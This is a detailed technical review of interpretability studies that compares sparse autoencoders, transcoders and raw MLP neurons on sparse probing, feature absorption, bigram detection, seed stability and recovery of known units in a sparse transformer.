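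An SAE that explained only 17% of the variance in its target got the highest score in the table, 80.0, so good reconstruction isn't necessary for a good probing score. The Gemma scores also show that a transcoder's richer input doesn't guarantee a higher score when the probe uses few latents.

Differences in how often latents fire might help explain the Gemma result. Paulo and colleagues compared the dictionaries at one layer of each model and found that SAEs had more latents that fire on a large share of tokens, while transcoders had more that fire rarely. SAEBench's averaging favours frequently active latents and its probe does not penalize them, so they could have helped the SAEs. But the difference in firing rates appeared on all three models, and the SAEs led only on Gemma, so it can't fully explain the result.

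Layer 0 of Pythia suggests that a dictionary can score well on this test without using context. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP's output depends only on the current token. Yet the layer 0 SAE scored 71.9, the highest of the six Pythia SAEs. When averaged over a text, its latents can reflect only which tokens the text contains and how often. That information is evidently quite useful for many of SAEBench's tasks, such as recognizing French or Python.

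The linear skip path did not seem to hurt the latents' probing scores, even though it can carry concepts that would otherwise need latents. On Pythia, the skip transcoders beat the plain ones at five of six layers, by 1.9 points on average. The skip path may free latents to represent other concepts, although the lead is small enough to be partly noise.

### Which k the scores use

The results tables do not give k, but the scores suggest k = 1. The averages for Pythia-160M are between 67% and 70%. Chanin measured about the same with one latent on GPT-2 small, a model of similar size, and 82.2% with five. The Gemma scores range from 70.6% to 80.0%, below the 85% or more that he measured with five latents on that model.

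SAEBench also focuses on k = 1, so that is the most likely setting, but the comparison can't prove it. An SAE trained on one MLP's output may contain less information about a concept than a residual-stream SAE, so its score with five latents might be similar to a residual-stream SAE's score with one. The choice of k affects how large a difference in scores has to be to be meaningful.

### How many differences exceed the noise

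Chanin's noise threshold for comparing two single scores at k = 1 is 3.5 points. By this standard, 7 of the 16 differences between skip transcoders and SAEs count:

| Model | Layers compared | Skip transcoder ahead by more than 3.5 points | SAE ahead by more than 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The plain transcoders on Pythia add six comparisons, and the difference exceeds the threshold in three of them. The transcoder scores higher at layers 2 and 6, and the SAE at layer 0. In total, 10 of the 22 differences between a transcoder and an SAE exceed the threshold, seven in favour of transcoders and three in favour of SAEs. Two of the ten exceed it by only 0.1 points.

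If the dictionaries were equally good and the threshold were right, about one comparison in 20 would exceed it. Ten of the 22 did, which is far too many for evaluation noise to explain.

The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from one residual-stream SAE, and Chanin's other SAEs had thresholds as low as 1.2 points. With a threshold of 1.2, which is also his figure for k = 5, 13 of the 16 differences between skip transcoders and SAEs would count, eight favouring skip transcoders and five favouring SAEs. Changing the threshold changes how many differences look real, but the results remain mixed.

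The threshold also doesn't account for variation between training runs, so a real gap between two particular dictionaries can still be weak evidence of which method is better.

The variation between layers gives some idea of this larger uncertainty. If a skip transcoder were reliably better than an SAE, the gap should have the same sign at most layers and a similar size. Treating the layers of a model as repeated trials gives these 95% confidence intervals for the average gap:

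| Comparison with the SAE | Average gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, transcoder | +1.0 | −3.7 to 5.6 |
| Pythia, skip transcoder | +2.9 | −0.3 to 6.1 |
| Llama, skip transcoder | +1.1 | −1.2 to 3.5 |
| Gemma, skip transcoder | −2.9 | −7.1 to 1.4 |

All four intervals include zero. When the 16 comparisons with skip transcoders are pooled, skip transcoders lead by an average of 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.8. These intervals are approximate because layers of one model are not independent and all layers are tested on the same tasks. They still show that the data are compatible with no general difference between the two methods and with a modest advantage for skip transcoders.

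### The paper's claims and its tables

The paper's introduction describes the SAEBench results as an improvement. The body claims only similar performance on sparse probing, with a small edge for skip transcoders in later layers. The tables support the claim of similar performance better than the claim of an edge.

The skip transcoder outperforms the SAE in later layers mainly on Pythia, where it leads by 3.3 to 4.7 points at layers 6, 8 and 10. On Llama, its average lead is 1.8 points over layers 0 to 6 but only 0.2 over layers 8, 10 and 14, and the SAE is ahead at two of those three. On Gemma, the SAE is ahead at all three layers, and by more at layers 14 and 18 than at layer 10.

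Pythia-160M is also the weakest basis for a general claim. Karvonen and colleagues treated Gemma 2 2B as more representative because the smaller model may represent labelled concepts poorly. If Gemma's results should count for more, the probing evidence tends to favour SAEs. But three layers of one model are not much evidence either, especially when its SAEs reconstructed their targets badly.

The study also lacks two controls that would help explain the scores. The first is an SAE trained on the MLP's input, which would show whether the transcoders' lead on Pythia came only from using that input. The second is an encoder with random weights. At k = 1, the SAEs with random encoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* averaged 68.5% on larger models, about as high as the trained dictionaries scored on Pythia. Without the same baseline on Pythia, it is unclear how much any of the three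 dictionaries gained from training.

### Feature absorption

The absorption results are too noisy to favour either kind of dictionary. Lower scores mean less absorption. (The revised SAEBench presents one minus the score in its results, so higher is better there.)

| Model | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.1 | – | 46.1 |
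| Gemma 2 2B | 30.0 | – | 31.4 |

These percentages are averages over layers, and the scores vary widely between layers. The Llama SAE scored 82.6 at layer 6 and 0.1 at layer 14. The skip transcoder for the same model scored 4.7 at layer 0 and 75.1 at layer 8. Most individual scores have an uncertainty of more than 10 points. At layer 18 of Gemma, the SAE scored 26.3 ± 23.7 and the skip transcoder 53.3 ± 19.6, so even a gap of 27 points is hard to interpret. The SAE had less absorption at 11 of the 18 layers and the skip transcoder at the other seven.

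Paulo and colleagues did not expect transcoders to do better on this test. They reason that a transcoder's latents should reflect what the layer needs to process its input. Suppose an MLP responds to the word "short" because of its meaning and does nothing with its first letter. A transcoder with a latent for "short" and no general latent for words starting with S would then describe the MLP correctly, so a high absorption score would not indicate a fault.

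This explanation is reasonable, but it applies to the output SAE too. That SAE has the same target as the transcoder, so representing first letters wouldn't reduce its loss either if the MLP's output doesn't contain them. On Llama and Gemma, the averages differ by less than two points, so there may be no real difference to explain.

More basically, SAEBench's absorption formula does not suit transcoders. If the first-letter direction comes from the MLP's input, a transcoder's decoder columns overlap with it only by chance. Suppose the main latent for the letter S contributes 0.05 along that direction, and 40 unrelated latents contribute 0.005 each. The score would be 0.20/0.25, or 80%, although no latent has absorbed anything.

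Taking the direction from the MLP's output avoids this mismatch, but a score near zero may then mean only that there was almost nothing to absorb. This might explain the Llama SAE's score of 0.1 at layer 14, or the SAE might really have had almost no absorption.

### Should researchers switch to skip transcoders?

Paulo and colleagues recommend skip transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs. This seems right for circuit analysis, the purpose for which transcoders were developed. According to *Gemma Scope 2*, a 2025 Google DeepMind technical paper on a large public set of SAEs and transcoders, transcoders help because the direct connections between their latents in different layers become linear when the model's attention patterns are held fixed. The skip path keeps these connections linear, and in Paulo and colleagues' experiments it also improved reconstruction without making the latents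 less interpretable.

Sparse probing adds only a little to the case for switching. It suggests that switching does not usually much reduce a researcher's ability to detect labelled concepts with a few latents, though on Gemma the loss averaged almost three points. The argument for switching has to rest on circuit analysis, fidelity and interpretability. Someone who only wants to detect concepts in an MLP's output has little reason to retrain existing SAEs, and may not need a learned dictionary. Shabalin, who also worked on this study, and Piotrowski later found that the model's own neurons match or beat transcoders on sparse probing.

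The skip path also has a drawback that none of these scores measure. Its matrix is linear, so researchers can trace effects through it, but it isn't divided into a few active parts that a person could label. The more of the MLP's behaviour the skip path carries, the less the latents explain. Training a plain transcoder alongside the skip version, as Paulo and colleagues did for Pythia, would show how much the skip path carries.

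The recommendation is less well supported for residual-stream SAEs, which Paulo and colleagues did not test. This gap is important because most SAEs in public benchmarks read the residual stream, including all those that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench. Paulo and colleagues nevertheless prefer transcoders to residual-stream SAEs too, citing *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024).

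Balagansky and colleagues studied whether SAEs at different layers of Gemma 2 learn the same features. They paired each latent at one layer with a latent at the next, choosing the pairs that minimized the total squared difference between their weights. The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each latent's firing threshold grows with it, so they first multiplied each latent's decoder column by its threshold to put the weights on a comparable scale. A language model then compared the written descriptions of the paired latents.

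In the first layers, the language model labeled almost no pairs as having the same meaning. The share of such pairs began to rise after about layer 10, and Balagansky and colleagues concluded that features persist over several layers. They attribute the poor matches in early layers mainly to large differences in L0 between the SAEs, so features may persist there too.

This persistence is a good reason to prefer transcoders for some questions. If a "basketball" latent appears in the residual-stream SAEs at layers 12, 13 and 14, the three latents represent much the same information, and none of them shows which layer first computed it. A transcoder latent belongs to one MLP and shows what that MLP adds in response to its input.

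For detecting concepts, however, it helps that information persists in the residual stream. A concept that layer 5 adds can still be available to a residual-stream SAE at layer 12, even if the MLP at layer 12 does not use it. The experiments on matching latents do not compare SAEs with transcoders, so they cannot show that transcoders are better at detecting concepts.

Existing scores do not settle the question either. The skip transcoders on Gemma scored between 70.6% and 76.0%, and Chanin's one-latent probes scored 75.6% and 72.2% on two residual-stream SAEs at layer 12. These figures are close, but the dictionaries come from different training runs and mostly different layers, and Paulo and colleagues used an earlier version of the test. *Gemma Scope 2* allows a better comparison because it includes residual-stream SAEs, MLP-output SAEs, and transcoders with and without skip paths, all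 for the same models. Running them on the 113 tasks of sae-probes would probably also reduce the noise.

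## Transcoders against the model's own neurons

A transcoder learns a new set of hidden units for an MLP, which already has its own neurons. If those neurons predict concepts as well as the transcoder's units do, training a transcoder needs some other justification. Few researchers made this comparison before 2025, because most believed neurons were too polysemantic to be worth testing.

That belief rested partly on a weak baseline. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier circuit studies had compared SAE latents with the entries of the MLP's output vector rather than its neurons. When they traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's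 preference almost perfectly, which made neuron circuits about as small and faithful as SAE circuits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested what transcoders add beyond the model's own neurons. Shabalin had co-written *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, which recommended transcoders.

### Making neurons and latents comparable

A latent is never negative, but a neuron in a gated MLP can be. Its activation is

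a = φ(g) · u, with g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

where φ is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. Strong activations nearly always have a positive g, so the sign of a is the sign of u. The neuron adds a times its output direction to the MLP's output, so its positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0). A neuron with a value of 3 on French, −3 on Python and 0 elsewhere becomes one unit for French and one for Python.

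Each unit also gets a direction to compare with a latent's encoder weights. When g is large, a is roughly g · u. If w_gate and w_up are perpendicular and equally long, this product is most positive when x points along w_gate + w_up and most negative when x points along w_gate − w_up. In the models examined, w_gate and w_up are approximately perpendicular.

The second treatment is pruning, which keeps the 32, 64 or 128 strongest neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. This makes the neurons about as sparse as a transcoder.

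The paper is not entirely clear about which treatment the probing experiments used. The neurons are pruned according to the main text, "dense" in one results table, and split by sign in another. The method as described includes the split but no pruning, so the main results probably come from neurons that were split but not pruned. This matters because an unpruned neuron is nonzero on nearly every token, whereas a latent is usually zero. A probe can use small differences between weak activations that pruning would erase.

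### Results on the 113 tasks

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues on nine model-transcoder pairs. The table gives average AUCs. A task counts as a win for whichever has the higher AUC, if the difference is more than 0.005.

| Model (number of latents) | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 | Tasks won at k = 1, neurons–transcoder |
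|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (33,000) | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79–15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (131,000) | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 80–15 |
| Gemma 3 4B (262,000) | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70–18 |
| Qwen 3 8B (164,000) | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83–13 |
| Qwen 3 4B (164,000) | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 79–15 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B (164,000) | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 80–15 |
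| Gemma 3 1B (16,000) | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 82–12 |
| Gemma 2 2B (131,000, skip) | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87–8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (131,000, skip) | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 83–6 |

The neurons score higher than the transcoder latents in every row and at every k, by an average of 0.046 with one unit, 0.025 with four and 0.020 with 16. They do so with fewer units to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B has 28,672 units per layer after the split, slightly fewer than the number of latents in its smaller transcoder, and Gemma 2 2B has 18,432, compared with 131,000 transcoder latents.

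The largest gap is for a skip transcoder, whose linear path could carry concepts that the latents would otherwise represent. But the other skip transcoder trails by 0.044, about the average gap, so the skip path doesn't explain the overall result.

Neurons also lead in all eight models at k = 1 in the paper's other table, which uses the "dense" neurons. In most models, both neurons and transcoders score about 0.02 lower there. The sign split can't explain the drop, since it doesn't affect transcoders, and the paper gives no reason for it. The neurons' lead is nearly the same in both tables except on Llama 3.1 8B, where it is 0.011 in one and about 0.04 in the other, so that model's result is less certain than the rest.

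All these scores are also somewhat too high, because Shabalin and Piotrowski probed every layer and, for each task, kept the layer with the highest AUC on the test set. If a model had 26 equally good layers and each measured AUC had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of the 26 would be about 0.02 above the true value. The real bias is probably smaller, because all layers are tested on the same texts and their errors should be correlated.

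This bias applies to both sides, so it would distort the comparison only if it were larger for neurons. If the transcoders' error were 0.01, the neurons' error would have to be about 0.033 to create a lead of 0.046 under the same assumptions. That seems unlikely, and the neurons also score higher on most tasks in every row. The lead is probably real, but the scores aren't comparable with those from studies that fixed the layer in advance.

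Choosing the layer after probing also changes what the comparison measures, because a neuron from layer 8 may be compared with a latent from layer 20. The result shows that the model has a better single neuron somewhere, but not that the neurons in a particular MLP outperform that MLP's transcoder.

### A different order in SAEBench

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had already evaluated neurons with SAEBench. They also tested a version that kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token, but they did not split neurons by sign. Their main results come from one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the probes apparently used five units.

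| Units | Probing, Gemma | Automated interpretability, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Automated interpretability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's output | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.879 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | – | – |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.876 | 0.751 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.832 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.837 | 0.656 |

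In these two layers, the neurons are slightly worse at sparse probing than the transcoder (by 2.7 points) and the SAEs (by 1.9 and 0.3 points). Ye and colleagues describe the neurons as comparable or slightly better.

The two studies disagree on whether the transcoder or the neurons do better on Gemma 2 2B. They used different transcoders, tasks, scores and values of k. They also pooled tokens differently. The probes for the 113 tasks read only the last token, so they miss any latent that fired only earlier in the text, while SAEBench's averaging includes it. The difference in pooling could explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has tested both the transcoder latents and the neurons with both pooling methods.

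Pruning to only ten neurons lowers probing accuracy by 5.9 points on Gemma and 4.4 on Llama, to below the level of random neurons. But it raises the interpretability score by about six points on both models, almost to the level of the SAEs. The weak activations that pruning removes apparently help a probe but make the neuron harder to describe. If the neurons in the 113-task comparison were unpruned, some of their lead may come from activations that a person could not interpret.

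Scores on the other SAEBench tests are less informative about neurons than they appear. Neurons had almost no feature absorption, but the absorption test is unsuitable for them for the same reason it is unsuitable for transcoders. On RAVEL, every method's edits left unrelated facts unchanged in at least 94% of cases but changed the intended fact in about 1% or fewer. An edit that does nothing would produce the same pattern.

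Ye and colleagues also had a co-author rate the interpretability of 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which kind each unit was. The rater found 27 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 14 neurons, 18 pruned neurons and 15 SAE latents. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from latents for surface patterns such as a particular word. Each of the four methods had between 8 and 11 units for broader concepts. This is weak evidence because there was only one rater, but a gap between 27 and 14 out of 50 is unlikely to be due to chance.

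### Detecting two-word phrases

Of the 113 tasks, the ones where transcoders beat neurons were consistently about detecting two-word phrases, or bigrams, a type of task from Gurnee and colleagues. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from 1,500 bigrams that are common in web text and whose words occur together much more often than by chance.

Each bigram has 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 negatives. Half of the negatives contain only the first word and half only the second. For "social security", a unit that responds to "security" whatever word comes before it will fail, because "national security" is a negative. The researchers probed the first six layers and this time used validation data to choose the best one.

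| Model and units | AUC by layer, k = 1 | AUC by layer, k = 8 | Strongest example contains the bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

The transcoders win at every layer. The neurons' scores are still high, especially with eight neurons. (The average AUC of 0.988 that the paper's text gives for neurons must come from probes on several neurons, at least for Gemma, since single neurons there stay below 0.9.)

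The last column is based on the text that most activated each selected unit. For Gemma, that text contained the bigram in about three out of four cases for the transcoder's units and never for the model's own neurons.

A hypothetical neuron shows how both results can be true. Suppose it activates at 2 on "social security", 0 on "national security" and "social media", and 9 on "prime factors". The test for "social security" contains no examples of "prime factors", so a cut-off of 1 separates positives from negatives perfectly and the AUC is 1. But the neuron activates most strongly on "prime factors", which has nothing to do with social security.

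The balanced test also does not account for how rare the bigrams are. The rarest occur about three times per million tokens, so even if a neuron fires on every occurrence, nearly all of its activations may be on other text.

An eight-neuron probe can also combine neurons that each respond to many phrases, as Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". The layer then contains the information, but no single neuron is dedicated to it.

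The check on strongest examples is strict, so a latent for government benefits in general might fail it and still be useful. The result also depends on training. The plain TopK transcoder for Qwen matched the Matryoshka version's AUC but rarely passed the check, so transcoders, like neurons, can have high AUC without a dedicated unit.

Having more neurons may help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many small MLPs. These MLPs have about 90,000 neurons per layer in total, and the best neurons passed the check for 20.1% of bigrams. That is close to the rate for the Matryoshka transcoder on Qwen and far above the rates for the neurons of the two ordinary models.

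The bigram results support Shabalin and Piotrowski's view that sparse probing is the wrong test of which concepts a transcoder represents, but this objection also weakens their own result on the 113 tasks. They acknowledge that the best-scoring neurons may only be correlated with the concepts. They did not report the check on strongest examples for those tasks, so transcoders may have more dedicated latents there too, despite their lower AUCs. That check would take little work, because the probes have already selected the units.

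### Latents that copy neurons

Neurons and latents overlap more than the comparison so far implies. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder weights both closely match those of the same neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In most of the 13 public transcoders they studied, these latents form a separate cluster rather than one end of a continuous range.

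Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other latents. These are the figures two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The share depends on the layer and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeds 50% in seven. Early layers usually have fewer neuron features, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early neurons are more often in superposition.

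This also happens in SAEs. In one trained on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B, latents that matched a neuron's output direction, at a lower matching threshold of 0.5, made up 4.4% of the dictionary and 19% of activations.

Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap. Only 3.2% of the latents in their Gemma 2 2B transcoder matched a neuron, and 66% resembled no neuron. But they required a similarity of 0.9, counted latents instead of activations, and did not split neurons by sign. A latent that copied the negative side of a neuron would have the opposite output direction, so it would not count as a match.

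In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same contexts. This may help explain why transcoders do worse on the 113 tasks, because even a latent with nearly the same weights as the best neuron is zero on many tokens where the neuron has a small, informative value. Probing pruned neurons, or the latents' values before the sparsity rule is applied, would test this.

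### Retraining and local behaviour

If a latent reflects something in the MLP, a second training run should produce it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted the latents whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run.

With about 256,000 latents, roughly 20,400 recurred, and 62% of these were neuron features. With a million latents, about 22,000 recurred, and 48% were neuron features. Making the dictionary four times larger thus added very few stable latents. The number of stable latents stayed close to 20,480, the number of units in that layer after splitting its neurons by sign.

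JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. So at least four-fifths of the stable latents did not match a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. Most of the public transcoders in their study use JumpReLU, so their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to the MLP is too broad.

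A latent that doesn't recur may also be less arbitrary than it appears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable SAE latents rarely reappear individually but together span nearly the same directions in each run. Different runs may divide the same information differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which also compares transcoders across seeds, treats consistency as desirable but faithfulness to the model's mechanism as probably more important.

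The evidence on faithfulness comes from Jacobian alignment, which measures how similarly the MLP and the transcoder respond to small input changes. In layer 22, the neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's alignment of about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. The late layers of six public Gemma transcoders showed a similar pattern.

Neuron features unsurprisingly do well here, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per neuron, and a latent that copies a neuron contributes nearly the same matrix. The other latents account for about a third of activations but add almost nothing, which is more informative. They may still help predict the MLP's output on ordinary text, but without matching how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

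Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested larger changes in an experiment on arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting these to zero cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the output, and removing them all cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

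They regard the 24 latents as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 is worse than removing only the other 63, which suggests that the 24 can partly make up for the others. A latent that looks useless when removed alone may therefore still matter.

The number of neuron features also depends on how training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each latent's encoder at a neuron's direction, 92% of encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. In one comparison, the unexplained variance rose only from 19.5% to 20.9%. Very different sets of latents can therefore reconstruct the output about equally well.

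### What transcoders still add

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output clearly better than the model's own neurons do. In Ye and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 2B, the ten strongest neurons explained 16% of the variance in the output, and a transcoder with about nine times as many active units explained 64%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, at equal sparsity, pruned neurons reconstruct the output much less well than transcoders.

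Pruned neurons can, however, preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the pruned neurons' output. Replacing the MLPs with these corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than replacing the MLPs with transcoders. But they trained the correction partly to preserve those predictions, and they didn't train the transcoders to do so. Giving the transcoders the same correction would make the comparison fairer.

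The second reason to use a transcoder, especially in early layers, is that it can have latents for fine-grained concepts. The bigram test gives the best evidence for this, and a small case study suggests how such latents arise. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also fires on "transparent", one on colours in general, and one on similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only "red". One latent's output direction was roughly a weighted sum of the output directions of four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. A public transcoder for the same layer had no such latent in its circuit for this prompt. The circuit had only neuron features, one of which mixed "red" and "transparent" as its neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents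 these more specific concepts.

Transcoder latents also remain easier to interpret than neurons when weaker activations are included. Weaker activations make learned latents harder to interpret too, but to a lesser degree. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) note in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE latents make sense only at high activation. They forced every latent to be 0 or 1, which made SAEs and transcoders easier to interpret but increased reconstruction error.

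Neurons need no training and have no reconstruction error when none are pruned, so they are an easy baseline for any new transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend splitting them by sign and keeping about 64 per token. They also advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons, since these may mostly be imperfect copies of the neurons. Sparse probing would not have revealed this problem, because on Llama 3.1 8B a transcoder with about twice as many latents as neurons scored 0.843 and one with nine times as many scored 0.839.

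## Comparisons of transcoders and SAEs without probes

Researchers can also judge a dictionary without any labelled concepts. If they know a model's true units, they can compare the latents with those units directly. Otherwise, they can compare how accurately two dictionaries reconstruct the same vector with the same number of active latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery and reconstruction as separate goals, because a dictionary can reconstruct well without recovering the right structure. Two studies from 2026 compared transcoders with SAEs, one using each method.

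### A language model with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model whose MLPs are sparse by design. Unlike the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, this model's activations come from real text. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 entries, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP computes

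MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Row i of V_in is the key of neuron i, the input pattern that activates it. Column i of V_out is the neuron's value, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and TopK keeps eight of them active, so every output is a weighted sum of eight known vectors.

These neurons appear to be less polysemantic than ordinary ones, which matters because neurons as polysemantic as ordinary ones would be a poor standard. On an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 50%, a sample of 100 of these neurons scored 86.6%. Neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss scored 60.5%, and those from an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs scored 66.7%. The researchers also inspected 20 of the neurons by hand and could name a specific concept for each. One in layer 2 fires when a story states its moral, as in "learned a hard lesson".

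### How well each dictionary recovered the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs and transcoders on the output of layer 2. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents, so it had room for a copy of every neuron. To score a dictionary, they found the most similar learned vector for each true vector and averaged the similarities:

match = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

Here uᵢ is a true vector, rⱼ is a learned one and N is the number of neurons. A perfect copy scores 1. Random directions would score about 0.24, not 0, because the closest of 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions is always somewhat similar to the target.

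The main comparison used TopK with k = 8, the true number of active neurons. The other settings changed k or the sparsity method in the dictionaries, while the language model stayed the same. These are averages over three seeds:

| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Match with true values, transcoder | Match with true values, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
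| TopK, k = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder does better on both measures in every row. The match scores varied by about 0.0002 or less between seeds, and the smallest gap is 0.194, so noise in training the dictionaries can't explain the result. But comparing seeds doesn't measure variation between language models, since every dictionary was trained on the same layer of the same model.

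The transcoder also scores higher on a third measure, the match of the encoder weights, but that comparison is less fair. A transcoder's encoder can learn the neurons' keys, and its match with them ranges from 0.422 to 0.593. An SAE on the output never receives x, so its encoder cannot learn the keys. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared that encoder with the neurons' values, and the match ranged from 0.314 to 0.415.

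Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only partly. Its match of 0.709 could mean that every learned vector is about 45 degrees away from its neuron's value, or that the transcoder copied 62% of the neurons exactly and matched the rest no better than chance. On the second reading, the SAE would have copied 29% exactly.

Yet the transcoder's reconstruction error was below 1%. One likely reason is that the match score weights every neuron equally, while a neuron that rarely fires hardly affects the error. The neuron for morals, for example, fires on only 0.03% of tokens.

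SAEs and transcoders both matched the true units least well with Matryoshka training, possibly because those units have no built-in hierarchy. The smaller nested dictionaries have too few latents for 8,192 neurons, so each latent has to combine many neurons. The same pressure to combine seems to help on SAEBench, where many concepts are broad.

### Why the SAEs did worse

Korznikov and colleagues find the result surprising because the transcoder has the harder task. The SAE only has to find some sparse code for its input vector, while the transcoder has to learn both which inputs activate each neuron and what the neuron adds. The SAE's decoder is also large enough to hold all the true values.

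They attribute the difference to the training objective, since only the transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's response to its inputs. They add that having the same form as the MLP isn't the only reason the transcoder does better, since it also does better with k = 4, k = 16, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, where the forms differ.

These variations do not rule out a simpler explanation. An SAE needs more than a suitable decoder, because its encoder also has to infer which eight neurons were active from only the sum of their outputs. Suppose that the neurons' values point in random directions, that seven neurons are active with strength 1 and one with strength 0.5, and that each latent measures how far the output points along its neuron's value. The weak neuron's latent would be about 0.5, but about a dozen inactive neurons' latents would be higher because their values happen to overlap slightly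 with those of the active neurons. TopK would probably keep one of those latents instead of the weak neuron's.

Training can improve on this simple encoder, but each latent still uses only one weighted sum of the output. The transcoder's task is easier in this respect because its encoder takes x as input, and the neurons' keys are exactly the right detectors there. With k = 8 it could copy the MLP perfectly. With the other settings it could not, but the keys would still be excellent detectors.

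Training only an SAE's encoder, with its decoder fixed at the true values, could separate the two explanations. If the error stayed high, the encoder would be the bottleneck, and ordinary training might be moving the decoder away from the true values to compensate for the encoder.

### How far the result carries to ordinary models

The size of the transcoder's lead probably depends on the sparse design. In an ordinary MLP, most neurons are at least slightly active on every token, so no transcoder with a few active latents can copy the MLP exactly. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and colleagues' plain transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output slightly less accurately than their output SAEs did. In the Sparse Transformer, the transcoder's error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

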